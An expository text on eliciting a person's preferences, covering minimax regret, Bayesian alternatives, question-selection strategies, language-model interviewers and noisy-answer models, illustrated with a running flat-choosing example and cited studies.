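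In the flat example, the difference in utility between two flats is linear in w, so it is largest at one end of the feasible interval. Before any questions, w can be anything from 0 to 1. If w is 1, flat A is worth 1 and flat C is worth 0.6, so choosing C loses 0.4. If w is 0, flat B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.7, so choosing C loses 0.2. C has a max regret of 0.4, while A and B each have a max regret of 0.7, so C is the minimax choice.

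Larger problems need a search. One of Boutilier and colleagues' test problems was a car rental with about 62 billion possible configurations. Their program first finds the best choice against a short list of the opponent's possible replies. It then finds the reply that would hurt this choice most, adds it to the list and chooses again, until no reply outside the list does more damage than those on it. For the car rental, 63 replies were enough.

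### Two answers that settle the choice

The system recalculates the minimax regret after each answer and keeps asking questions until it falls below a threshold, τ. The table shows each flat's max regret for someone who prefers C to the other two.

| Flat | No answers (w from 0 to 1) | After "C over A" (w from 0 to 0.556) | After "C over B" as well (w from 0.4 to 0.556) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
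| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the middle column, the assistant switches its recommendation from C to B even though the person has just chosen C over A. It switches because the answer ruled out the high values of w, the only ones that made B a bad choice. For the remaining values, C can be better than B by at most 0.078, but B can be better than C by as much as 0.2.

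When the person then chooses C over B, the regret of C falls to zero, because C is at least as good as the other two flats for every remaining w. No further question could improve the recommendation. But w could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.556, so the assistant can't tell whether this person cares more about quiet or about the commute.

With a threshold of 0.1, the assistant would have stopped after one answer and recommended B. If the person's w is 0.5, B gives them 0.05 less utility than the best flat. That loss is as bad as a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of a perfect flat in a standard gamble. The method needs utilities even though the flats involve no risk, because the assistant may recommend a slightly worse flat to avoid asking another question, and a ranking wouldn't show how much worse that flat is.

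Boutilier and colleagues also mention stopping when regret reaches zero or when the likely improvement no longer justifies more questions. Requiring zero regret can be impractical, since they show that in some problems no finite number of questions achieves it.

### Loose bounds and tight ones

If the answers leave a wide range of utility functions possible, the minimax choice is little more than a hedge and could still be much worse than the best option. Before the interview, the assistant could guarantee only that C would be at most 0.4 worse than the best flat, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Boutilier and colleagues' car rental problem, the initial minimax regret was about 18% of the value of the best car. In a house-buying problem with 48 million possible houses, it was 40%.

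Asking questions reduced the average regret quickly. For the car rental, it was under 2% after 80 questions and close to zero after 160. For the houses, it fell below 5% after about 120. Answering that many questions would be a very long interview for someone renting a car, though the car utility function had 150 unknown numbers. The simulated users answered every question accurately, so the results show how fast the method works under ideal conditions.

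*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Regan and Boutilier, shows how little a system may need to know about a user. In the problems it studies, a system takes a long series of actions, and the user's preferences are expressed as a reward for each action in each situation. In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, it took fewer than 100 questions on average to reduce the regret to zero. By then, the intervals in which the rewards could lie still had 67.8% of their original total length. A rival procedure that always asked about the widest interval cut the total length to 15.6% but reduced the regret more slowly, because much of what it learned had no bearing on the decision.

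In the same experiments, the system usually found a near-optimal plan within 50 questions and spent the rest of the interview proving that the plan was near-optimal. Similarly, in the flat example, C was both the first and the last recommendation, so the two questions only assured the person with a w of 0.5 that C was right. That assurance has some value, because before the interview the assistant could not tell this person from someone for whom C would be 0.4 worse than A.

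### What a regret of zero takes for granted

Max regret is a maximum over the functions in U. If the person's real utility function isn't in U, their loss can be larger than the max regret, and the calculation won't show this.

A wrong formula can exclude the person's real utility function from the start. If the person who judges each flat by its worse feature gave the same two answers, the assistant would calculate a max regret of zero for flat G, even though that person would get 0.25 less utility from G than from H.

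A wrong answer can also rule out the person's real utility function. Suppose someone has a w of 0.1, wants flat B, and presses the wrong button when asked to choose between A and C. The assistant concludes that w is at least 0.556, finds that A now has a regret of zero, and stops, although A is worth only 0.28 to this person and B is worth 0.84. A slip on such an easy question should be rare. Slips are more likely when two flats are almost equally good, and a single slip then usually loses less utility.

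*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) points out that standard minimax regret methods can't handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. Boutilier and colleagues note that their procedures never ask a question whose answer could conflict with earlier ones. This keeps the calculation running, but a mistaken answer will always look consistent. A system that allows for random errors can't completely rule out every utility function that conflicts with an answer. It has to use a less strict method, such as assigning a probability that the answer is wrong.

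### A guarantee for one set of options

Now suppose flats A, B and C are gone and only two new flats are available. Flat E is perfectly quiet with a terrible commute (1, 0), and flat F is the reverse (0, 1). Their utilities are w and 1 − w. The assistant still knows that w is between 0.4 and 0.556.

If the assistant recommends E and w is 0.4, the person loses 0.2. If it recommends F and w is 0.556, they lose 0.111. F is therefore the minimax choice, with a regret of 0.111. The same feasible utility set gave a regret of zero for the old flats, so the guarantee has to be worked out again when the options change. The earlier answers still help, because without them E and F would each have a max regret of 1 and the assistant would have no basis for choosing between them.

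One response is to learn only what each decision requires, similar to the approach in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, and to ask again when the options change.

The other approach is to learn the weights themselves. Zilberstein and colleagues do this because the available transplant policies will change. They point out that approximately correct weights remain approximately correct when the options change, whereas a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally apply to another. They also wanted to average the participants' utility functions into one for the community, which they couldn't have done with only a safe choice for each participant.

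In the flat formula, changing w by 0.01 changes the difference in utility between any two flats with scores from 0 to 1 by at most 0.02. So if the assistant acts on the midpoint of its interval for w, the person can't lose more utility than the width of the interval, whatever flats come on the market, including E and F. After the two answers, the width is 0.156. Two more questions that each halve the interval would reduce it to 0.039. Few questions are needed when only one weight is unknown, but the heart transplant study, which had six attributes, took about 40 per person.

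Learning the weights turns out to be the same as minimising regret over a very rich set of options. Zilberstein and colleagues take every imaginable profile of scores whose squares sum to 1, and scale the weights in the same way. The best profile for a person with weights u is then the one whose scores equal their weights, and its utility is exactly 1. If the system estimates the weights as û and picks the profile that would be best under û, the person loses

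1 − û·u = ½‖û − u‖²

where û·u is the utility of the chosen profile to the person and ‖û − u‖ is the distance between the estimated and true weights. The loss can be small only if the estimate is close. For the error of 0.05 that the researchers allowed, the regret over this set has to fall to 0.00125. That is a much stricter demand than "no more than 0.1 on the flats now available", because this set includes options that would expose any mistake in the weights.

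### When nobody can list the options

The definition of max regret helps to explain why a general-purpose AI system that can invent its own options has no clear point to stop asking questions. Having many options isn't the obstacle, as the car rental problem shows. *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) even allows infinitely many, so a system can design a new option instead of picking one from a list. Its main application is a policy for allocating public housing in Los Angeles County, which had an estimated 58,000 homeless people and about 22,000 housing places.

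In these problems, people can write down constraints on which options are possible, and the program can search within them for the opponent's most damaging reply. We can't write such constraints for a system that might invent a new technology or a kind of plan no one has considered, so we can't calculate max regret and compare it with τ.

Knowing the weights approximately only partly solves the problem. The limit of 0.156 depends on every flat scoring between 0 and 1. If a system could produce outcomes ten times as far apart on both attributes, the same uncertainty about w could lead to ten times as much regret. The minimax regret for the enlarged versions of E and F would be 1.11, more than the difference between the best and worst flats in the original range.

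It seems safer for such a system to keep the feasible utility set and recalculate the regret before each important decision. With a threshold of 0.1, the regret of 0.111 for E and F would be too high, so the assistant would ask the person which they prefer. Either answer would bring the regret to zero. But this works only if the system identifies its options before acting and waits for a reply, and if the attributes in the formula cover what matters about the new options. The person would also have to keep answering questions for as long as the system is in use.

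### The worst case or the average

Minimax regret treats every function in the feasible utility set alike, however unlikely it is. The Bayesian alternative gives each function a probability and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Chajewska and colleagues estimated their prior, the distribution before a new patient answers any questions, from the utility functions of 51 pregnant women.

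Suppose a Bayesian assistant starts by treating every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It recommends C, as minimax regret does. After the answer "C over A", both methods switch to B. The max regret of B is 0.078, but its expected loss is only 0.011, since B is the best flat for most of the remaining values of w. With a threshold of 0.05, the Bayesian assistant would stop there and the minimax assistant would ask another question. The extra question would help a person whose w is 0.5, who would otherwise end up with B and lose 0.05, but it would waste the time of anyone whose w is below 0.4.

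A prior can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Chajewska and colleagues' model had 108 outcomes, yet with the looser of two stopping thresholds their system needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, but the largest was 0.28. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average and reduced the largest loss to 0.087. A low average is little comfort to someone who loses 0.28. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients objected to automated elicitation for this reason. They didn't want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low, and they wanted a guaranteed limit on the amount.

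The prior can also be hard to construct. With data from only 51 women, Chajewska and colleagues couldn't reliably learn how the utilities of different outcomes are correlated, so they treated them as independent, even though a woman's feelings about one outcome involving a child with Down's syndrome probably predict her feelings about another. Boutilier and colleagues argue that a reasonable prior for a wide range of users is often very difficult to construct, and that upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain.

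But bounds involve judgement too, and minimax regret can depend entirely on the most extreme functions they allow. After "C over A", the method prefers B to C only because C would lose so much if w were close to 0. Suppose nine out of ten earlier clients who gave this answer had a w of 0.5, and the tenth had a w of 0.1. The expected utility is then 0.654 for C and 0.624 for B, so an assistant that used this information would recommend C. The minimax assistant still recommends B, to guard against values of w near 0 that perhaps no client has. Boutilier and colleagues reply that this pessimism matters little in practice, because a few more questions usually make the regret very small. That is a good answer only if the person is willing to answer them.

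Even so, minimax regret is less pessimistic than the maximin rule, which picks the option with the highest worst-case utility. After "C over A", maximin chooses C because it is worth at least 0.64, regardless of how much better B might be. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, plans based on minimax regret came much closer to the true optimum than plans based on maximin.

Minimax regret is also awkward because an option nobody chooses can change the recommendation. Suppose w can be anything from 0 to 1 and only flats B and H are available, where H scores 0.55 on both attributes. B has a max regret of 0.25 and H has 0.35, so the assistant recommends B. If flat A is added, B's max regret rises to 0.7, because A would be far better if w were 1. H's rises only to 0.45, and A's is 0.7, so the assistant now recommends H, although it has learned nothing new about how the person compares B and H.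 The University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* includes an exercise in constructing such a case. An estate agent who wanted the person to take H could exploit this effect by advertising A.

The switch has some justification, because adding A changes what the person might miss by taking B. But few people would accept this reasoning from a human adviser, and expected utility avoids the switch by scoring each flat separately. The problem also disappears once the regret is zero, because the recommended flat is then the best one for every remaining w, and withdrawing another flat can't change that.

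Boutilier (2003) warned of a less obvious weakness in the Bayesian method, which is that decisions based on averaging over possible utility functions are sensitive to how those functions are represented. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. The average utility of flat E is 0.45 and that of F is 0.55, so the assistant recommends F. Doubling every number in the utility function for w = 0.7 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, because a utility function has no natural unit. But the averages become 0.8 for E and 0.7 for F, so the assistant now recommends E. Minimax regret has the same problem, since the doubling also raises the possible loss from choosing F from 0.4 to 0.8, above the 0.6 that E could lose. Both methods need a common scale for all the possible functions, such as 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. The flat formula has such a scale built in, but the scale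 is a convention that no answer from the person could confirm.

An assistant can combine the two methods. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using probabilities to pick the questions and regret to make the decision. Max regret is an upper limit on the expected loss under any prior over the feasible set, so the assistant can give the person both figures. Someone renting a flat on a short lease might accept an expected loss of 0.011 and take B, while someone about to buy it would have good reason to consider the max regret of 0.078 and answer one more question.

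## Choosing which question to ask next

The assistant can use max regret to decide when to stop asking questions. It also needs a rule for what to ask, because a badly chosen question takes the person as much effort as a good one and may leave the recommendation unchanged. The assistant has to choose a kind of question and then the options to include.

### What each kind of question reveals

The table applies five kinds of question to flat A, whose utility is 0.2 + 0.8w.

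| Kind of question | Example | What the assistant learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rating | "How good is flat A, from 0 to 100?" | A reply of 60 means that w is 0.5 |
| Bound question | "Would you rather have flat A, or a 60% chance of a perfect flat and a 40% chance of the worst one?" | Choosing A means that w is above 0.5 |
| Pairwise comparison | "Would you rather have flat A or flat B?" | Choosing A means that w is above 0.5 |
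| Accept or reject | "Would you take flat A?" | A yes means that A meets the person's minimum standard, whatever that is |
| Free conversation | "What do you want from a flat?" | Perhaps an attribute that the formula lacks |

An accurate rating gives the most information, but people often find it hard to put numbers on outcomes, and the formula can magnify a small mistake. Rating A too high by 0.08 shifts the estimate of w by 0.1. The same mistake about C shifts it by 0.8, because C's utility hardly depends on w.

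Boutilier and colleagues rely on bound questions, which ask whether a utility is above a certain value. If a bound question is posed as a standard gamble, the person only has to make a choice, though they still have to think about probabilities.

A pairwise comparison avoids probabilities too. But with many attributes, the answer constrains only a combination of the weights and may reveal little about any one of them. A person's indecision is also informative. If the assistant takes "too close to call" to mean that A and B differ by at most 0.05 in utility, w must be between 0.464 and 0.536, a much narrower range than either definite answer would leave.

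Accept-or-reject questions suit people who can judge a proposal but can't or won't explain their standards. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, imagine a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. For the lenient version, the rates are 1% and 2%. Sending two-thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one gives rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%. A hospital can say whether it accepts that mixture without sharing its private test data.

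The assistant learns little from one acceptance, because it doesn't know the person's minimum standard either. If the person would accept both A and B, it can't tell which they prefer. But if it can propose any mixture of the alternatives, it can find the boundary between the mixtures the person accepts and those they reject. That boundary determines their utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The number of questions this takes grows in proportion to the number of alternatives and to the logarithm of the precision required.

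### Learning the weights or settling the decision

The simplest strategy in Boutilier and colleagues' paper is called halve-largest-gap. The system keeps an upper and a lower bound on every unknown parameter and repeats two steps:

1. Find the parameter with the widest gap between its bounds.
2. Ask whether that parameter is above or below the midpoint of the gap.

Minimax regret can't exceed the sum of the widest gaps in each part of the formula. With n parameters, every n questions chosen by this strategy at least halve that sum, so reducing it from m to ε takes at most about n log₂(m/ε) questions. With 150 parameters, a hundredfold reduction takes at most about 1,000 questions.

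Few people would answer 1,000 questions, and many of those questions wouldn't affect the decision. Boutilier and colleagues' current-solution strategy is more selective:

1. Find the option with the smallest max regret.
2. Find the rival that could beat it by the most.
3. Among the parameters that determine the utility of these two options, ask about the one with the widest gap.

If the answer raises the lower bound for the leading option or lowers the upper bound for its rival, the possible loss shrinks. The opposite answer may leave it unchanged. The pairwise version asks the person which of the two options they prefer. If they choose the leading option, its regret against that rival falls to zero. Boutilier and colleagues proposed this version but tested only the version that asks about bounds.

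Suppose the person looking for a flat has a w of 0.45, so C is best for them. If each question halves the gap, we ask whether w is above 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375. After four answers, we know that w is between 0.4375 and 0.5, so C must be the best flat.

The current-solution strategy first asks the person to compare C, the leading option, with A, its strongest rival. The person chooses C, and B becomes the leading option, with A and C tied as its strongest rivals. If the assistant then asks about B and C, the person chooses C again, which settles the decision after two questions. The same two answers reduced the regret to zero in the earlier example.

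The other two questions may still have been useful. Knowing that w is at most 0.5 also shows that flat F is at least as good as flat E, whereas after the two current-solution answers, choosing F over E could still lose 0.111.

The current-solution strategy reduced average regret to under 2% after 80 questions in the car-rental simulation. Halve-largest-gap did much worse because it kept asking about combinations of features that no available car had. Boutilier and colleagues first describe the problem as having 435 parameters but give 150 when reporting these results, so the number of questions per parameter is uncertain.

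Calculating each current-solution question took 83 seconds on average, too long for a conversation. Stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were almost as good. A faster strategy is to take the option with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility, and ask about the widest gap in either. It took a tenth of a second per question and did about as well on the house-buying problem.

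Bayesian systems face the same choice between learning the weights and finding the best decision. A common rule is to ask the question with the largest expected information gain, the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this can waste questions, because many different parameters may lead to the same behaviour.

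Their alternative starts with a measure of how similar two utility functions are in the respects that matter, such as how they rank the options. For each possible question, the system considers each answer it might receive and calculates how similar, on average, two functions drawn from the remaining possibilities would be. It then asks the question with the highest average similarity.

The two rules select different questions about the flats. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the information gain rule selects "A or B?", which splits the range in half. For the second rule, suppose two weights count as similar if the same flat is best under both. Before any question, two randomly drawn weights are similar with probability 0.38. "A or B?" raises the expected probability to 0.74, but "A or C?" raises it to 0.78, so the second rule selects "A or C?".

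Ellis and colleagues tested their rule in a synthetic environment, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. The rule was up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to new settings. But the designer has to know which similarities will matter later. A measure based only on the three current flats would give the assistant no reason to prepare for E and F.

### Cutting, sieving and a combination

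When a system needs the weights themselves, it can treat the feasible utility set as a shape and ask questions that cut it down. Suppose the flat formula has a third attribute, the garden, and the three weights sum to 1. The possible weights then form a triangle, with equal weights at its centre. The assistant can describe one flat that scores 0.9 for quiet, 0.3 for commute and 0.6 for its garden, and another with the first two scores swapped. At equal weights, both have a utility of 0.6. If the person chooses the first, quiet must matter more to them than the commute, which rules out half the triangle.

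Cutting-plane methods repeat this with whatever shape remains after each answer. Zilberstein and colleagues use a version that finds the shape's "analytic centre", roughly the point that maximises the product of its distances from the boundaries. It then constructs two outcomes that are equally good under the weights at that point but differ along the direction in which the weights seem most uncertain, so either answer should rule out a large part of the shape.

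This method works well in practice, but nobody can say in advance how many questions a given accuracy will take. It can stall when the remaining region is small. After the last question, the width of the region shows how far off the estimate could be, provided the answers were accurate to within the assumed margin.

Progress can be slow when successive cuts are nearly parallel, because they keep trimming the region in the same direction. The method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* avoids this by making cuts at right angles to one another through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. After each full round of cuts, the upper bound on the region's width falls by at least a fixed proportion. The proof assumes error-free answers. In numerical tests with linear utilities, the method converged about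 as fast as the standard one.

Sieving also has a proven rate, but it eliminates candidates from a long list instead of cutting a shape. Zilberstein and colleagues adapted it from a 2026 optimisation algorithm. Their list covers the profiles whose squared scores sum to 1, so finding a person's best profile reveals their weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of candidates.
2. Ask enough pairwise comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst.
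3. Remove every candidate that the sorted sample shows to be no better than the best one in it.

The third step saves questions because one answer can settle many comparisons. Suppose someone prefers a flat scoring 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for commute to one scoring 0.6 on both. If their utility function is linear, they must also prefer the first flat to a third scoring 0.3 for quiet and 0.9 for commute, because that comparison involves the same trade-off at twice the size. The assistant can rule out the third flat without asking about it.

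In the original algorithm, each round removes at least half the candidates on average. In the adapted version, the expected number of questions grows no faster than d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), where d is the number of attributes and ε is the permitted error in the weights. The minimum for any method based on comparisons grows as d log(1/ε), so sieving may ask far more questions than necessary.

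Zilberstein and colleagues' hybrid method starts with a limited number of cutting-plane questions (30 in their study), then switches to sieving if the weights are still too uncertain. It uses the earlier cuts to discard candidates that couldn't be best under any remaining weights. This can only reduce the number of candidates, so the hybrid asks at most the sieving method's maximum number of questions plus those from the first phase.

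They compared the methods on simulated people with six attributes, using 20 random sets of weights for each accuracy target. Asking questions at random did not reach the targets within 250 questions. Sieving needed more than 100 as the target became stricter, and the cutting-plane method needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer than either of these or a version of minimax regret adapted to learn weights. It needed about as many as attribute-wise binary search, a 2024 method whose number of questions is close to the theoretical minimum.

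The hybrid's advantage over binary search appeared when the simulated people made mistakes. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated these mistakes by adding a random amount, between −δ and δ, to one of the two utilities before each choice. The hybrid's error was 30% lower than binary search's. With δ at 0.1, however, the researchers report only that the hybrid's error stayed below 0.35, while the target was 0.05.

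### Language models as interviewers

All these algorithms choose questions about attributes listed in advance, but a language model can also ask about things that aren't on the list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In their example, someone who says they like articles about tennis might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and the model can ask which.

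Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people using one of three methods: inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions. The interviews were about which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After five minutes, participants judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to predict their answers. The experiments had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic.

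GPT-4's questions were mainly compared with asking people to write a paragraph describing their preferences. The questions led to better predictions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so. In the version published in 2025, Li and colleagues report that GATE significantly outperformed existing methods for articles and email addresses but only matched them for moral judgements.

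The email task shows why a person's own description may not be enough. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer could have raised that case before the system started rejecting university addresses.

A persuasive interviewer might also change the preferences it is supposed to learn. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no overall shift, but they compared group averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

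GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may well be better interviewers. A more basic limitation is that GATE doesn't produce a feasible utility set. GPT-4 predicted answers directly from the transcript, so there was no set of remaining weights from which to calculate max regret, and the interview ended when time ran out. Li and colleagues suggest combining free-form questions with explicit measures of uncertainty. The assistant could start with a conversation to find out which attributes matter, then use pairwise comparisons to narrow the weights.

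*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives a language model a smaller role. A person first demonstrates a task to a robot, such as carrying coffee past a laptop and another person. People can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations may show clearly that the robot should avoid the laptop but mislead the robot about how close it can get to the other person.

The robot uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify which features the person taught poorly. It keeps what it learned about the others, treats the weights of the poorly taught features as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The language model is used only to help identify the irrelevant features. The robot then chooses pairwise comparisons by information gain, so it now tends to ask about the features it is unsure of.

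In simulations, this improved performance over standard questioning by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, sometimes explaining which feature the robot was unsure about and asking them to focus on it. Both the targeted starting point and the explanation improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. In this study, though, the researchers told the robot which features the person had taught poorly, so they didn't test whether it could identify those features itself.

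Directing someone's attention to one feature can make their answers less useful. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the version with explanations improved at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. In the flat example, if the assistant said, "Please focus on quiet", the person would choose the quieter flat, and the assistant would learn nothing about how much longer a commute they would accept in exchange.

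### When adaptive questions stop helping

In machine learning, active learning means that a system chooses each question based on earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues argued in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) that it depends on three assumptions that moral preferences may violate. These are that the person's preferences stay the same during the interview, that the assumed type of formula fits those preferences, and that the person's answers aren't too noisy.

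Halving the range with each question can fail if the person's preferences change. Suppose someone starts with a w of 0.9. After three questions, the assistant knows that w is above 0.875. The person then remembers how much they hate commuting, and their w falls to 0.3. Every later question concerns values above 0.875, so the person always gives the answer that points to a lower w, and the estimate settles at 0.875. The assistant recommends A, which is now worth 0.44 to them, even though B is worth 0.72. A randomly chosen question such as "B or C?" would have exposed the change.

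Keswani and colleagues simulated this problem with 50 artificial people in each setting, 3 to 15 features, and up to 50 comparisons. They compared two adaptive methods with random questions. One method used pairs close to the boundary where the predicted answer changes, and the other, a Bayesian method, selected questions by information gain. They scored each method by how often the fitted formula predicted the person's choice between two new cases.

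In some simulations, the person stopped caring about everything except their most important feature. When there were five features and the change came after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within ten more questions on average. When there were ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. Recovery was hardest when the person switched to an entirely new set of weights.

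Adaptive questions also helped less when the system assumed the wrong formula. In tests where the simulated people used if-then rules but the system fitted a linear formula, the Bayesian method was only slightly better than random questions when there were many features. With few features, the adaptive methods were no better or worse than random. They kept an advantage when the mismatch was small, for example when there were a few interactions among many features.

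The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged which option was better, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. If their weights varied from one question to the next, adaptive questioning had almost no advantage.

These results are a good reason to be cautious, but they don't show that random questioning is generally better. In many of the difficult cases, every method did badly and the adaptive ones were no worse. The Bayesian method also handled several problems much better than the other adaptive method, so some of the failures are specific to particular algorithms. And because the people were simulated, the study doesn't show how often real preferences change by this much during an interview.

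Keswani and colleagues suggest several remedies. A system can give less weight to early answers, or ignore them, if its designer expects people to work out their views as they go. It can also allow for interactions between features from the start. But the designer has to know which problem to expect. Discarding early answers from someone whose preferences were stable would waste that person's effort.

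A reasonable compromise is to choose most questions adaptively and include a few random ones, which can reveal that the person has changed their mind or that the formula is wrong. Learning from random questions alone was far too slow in Zilberstein and colleagues' simulations, even though the formula was correct and the weights never changed.

Randomness also helps in deciding whom to ask. Teh and Goldberg consider a developer who must choose a mixture of at least three alternatives and wants as few stakeholders as possible to reject it. If a fixed, non-random procedure questions only K of n stakeholders, the chosen mixture may have n − K more rejections than necessary, however many questions each of them answers. Choosing stakeholders at random avoids this. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, mixtures based on a random sample of 120 had, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections than the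 best possible mixture.

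## Allowing for random errors in the answers

Most of the methods described so far treat each answer as certain, so one slip can permanently rule out the person's real utility function.

### What one slip costs

Suppose the person looking for a flat has a w of 0.6. Flat A is worth 0.68 to them and flat C is worth 0.64, so they should pick A when the assistant asks them to compare A and C. The difference is small, and they pick C by mistake. They then compare B and C, and correctly pick C.

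As before, these two answers put w between 0.4 and 0.556 and give flat C a max regret of zero, so the assistant recommends it and stops. But this time the range excludes the true value, and the person loses 0.04.

The slip does more damage when the assistant uses the same range for other flats. If only flats E (1, 0) and F (0, 1) are available, it again picks F and reports that the person can lose at most 0.111. They actually lose 0.2, because E is worth 0.6 to them and F only 0.4. Another question might not expose the error. If the assistant first asks the person to choose between E and F, and they correctly say E, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.556. This answer is consistent with the earlier ones, so the assistant has no reason to suspect one was wrong.

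### Three response models

To allow for errors, the assistant needs a response model, an assumption about how answers depend on utilities. Zilberstein and colleagues use a margin of error, δ. If the person chooses one outcome over another, the system concludes only that the chosen one is at most δ worse. If the person calls it a tie, the system concludes that the two utilities differ by at most δ.

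With a margin of 0.05, "C over A" means w is at most 0.611, and "C over B" means it is at least 0.3. This range includes 0.6. The max regret of C is now 0.05 instead of zero, and the max regret of F against E is 0.222, which is more than the 0.2 the person would really lose.

A margin of δ lets the assistant keep calculating max regret, but the result is guaranteed only if no answer is wrong by more than δ. One careless click on an easy question breaks that condition. A wide margin is safer but makes the answers less informative. With a margin of 0.05, however many times the person says they prefer C to A, those answers alone can't bring the possible loss from choosing C below 0.05.

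Another approach is to assume a fixed error rate, for example that 10% of answers are wrong whatever the question. An answer then makes some values of w less probable without excluding any. If every w from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, then after the two answers there is a probability of about 20% that w is above 5/9 and A is the best flat. This model allows for careless mistakes, but its weakness is the assumption that people make as many errors when two options are almost equally good as when one is far better.

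The logistic model, also called the Bradley–Terry model, makes errors more likely when two options are close:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

The number β is the person's sensitivity to differences in utility. When β is zero, every answer is a coin toss. As β grows, the answers approach perfect accuracy, except when the two options are exactly tied. Chen and Liu derive the formula by assuming that the person adds a separate random error to the utility of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. The errors stand for things like limited attention, mood and misreading the question. The derivation assumes that they are independent from one answer to the next and have the same spread for every option.

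### Updating on an answer that might be wrong

Suppose the assistant thinks that w is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and that β is 20. The person says "C over A". The assistant works out how likely that answer was for each value of w, then divides each likelihood by the sum of the three (1.79).

| w | Utility of C minus utility of A | Probability of saying "C over A" | Probability of this w after the answer |
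| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.990 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.731 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | −0.13 | 0.069 | 0.04 |

The answer nearly rules out 0.7. C is better than A at both 0.3 and 0.5, but the answer still favours 0.3, because someone with a w of 0.5 would have said "A" about a quarter of the time. With a fixed error rate, the answer would be equally likely at both values.

If the answer was a mistake, later answers can correct for it. After "C over B", the probability that w is 0.7 rises from 0.04 to 0.08, and after "E over F" it rises to 0.20. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, describes the same kind of inference from observed behaviour, assuming that people's choices are roughly optimal.

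The result depends heavily on the sensitivity, β. If the assistant assumes a sensitivity of 100, the answer "C over A" leaves 0.7 with a probability of about one in a million, and a mistaken answer is almost as hard to undo as when the assistant treats answers as certain. With a sensitivity of 5, the probability is 0.21, but the interview will take much longer.

Because this method never completely rules out a value of w, max regret over all possible values stays at its initial level. The assistant has to use the expected loss instead, or calculate max regret after setting aside the least likely values. With the three values in the table, the expected loss from choosing C after the first two answers is about 0.025, whereas the assistant reported zero when it treated the answers as certain.

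### Why near-ties cause most of the errors

The next table shows how often someone with a w of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 20 would give the wrong answer to each of four questions.

| Question | Difference in utility | Chance of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or C? | 0.04 | 31% |
| B or C? | 0.10 | 12% |
| A or B? | 0.14 | 6% |
| E or F? | 0.20 | 2% |

If the assistant asks each question equally often, "A or C?" produces about three-fifths of the wrong answers. These mistakes matter little if nothing else depends on the answer, because at this sensitivity the chance of a wrong answer multiplied by the utility it would lose is at most 0.014 for any pair of flats. They matter more when the assistant uses an answer about two nearly equal flats to rule out weights, and then relies on the remaining weights to make a bigger decision.

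Adaptive questioning makes random errors more likely because, as the range of possible values for w narrows around the true value, the flats in each new question become closer to equally good for that person.

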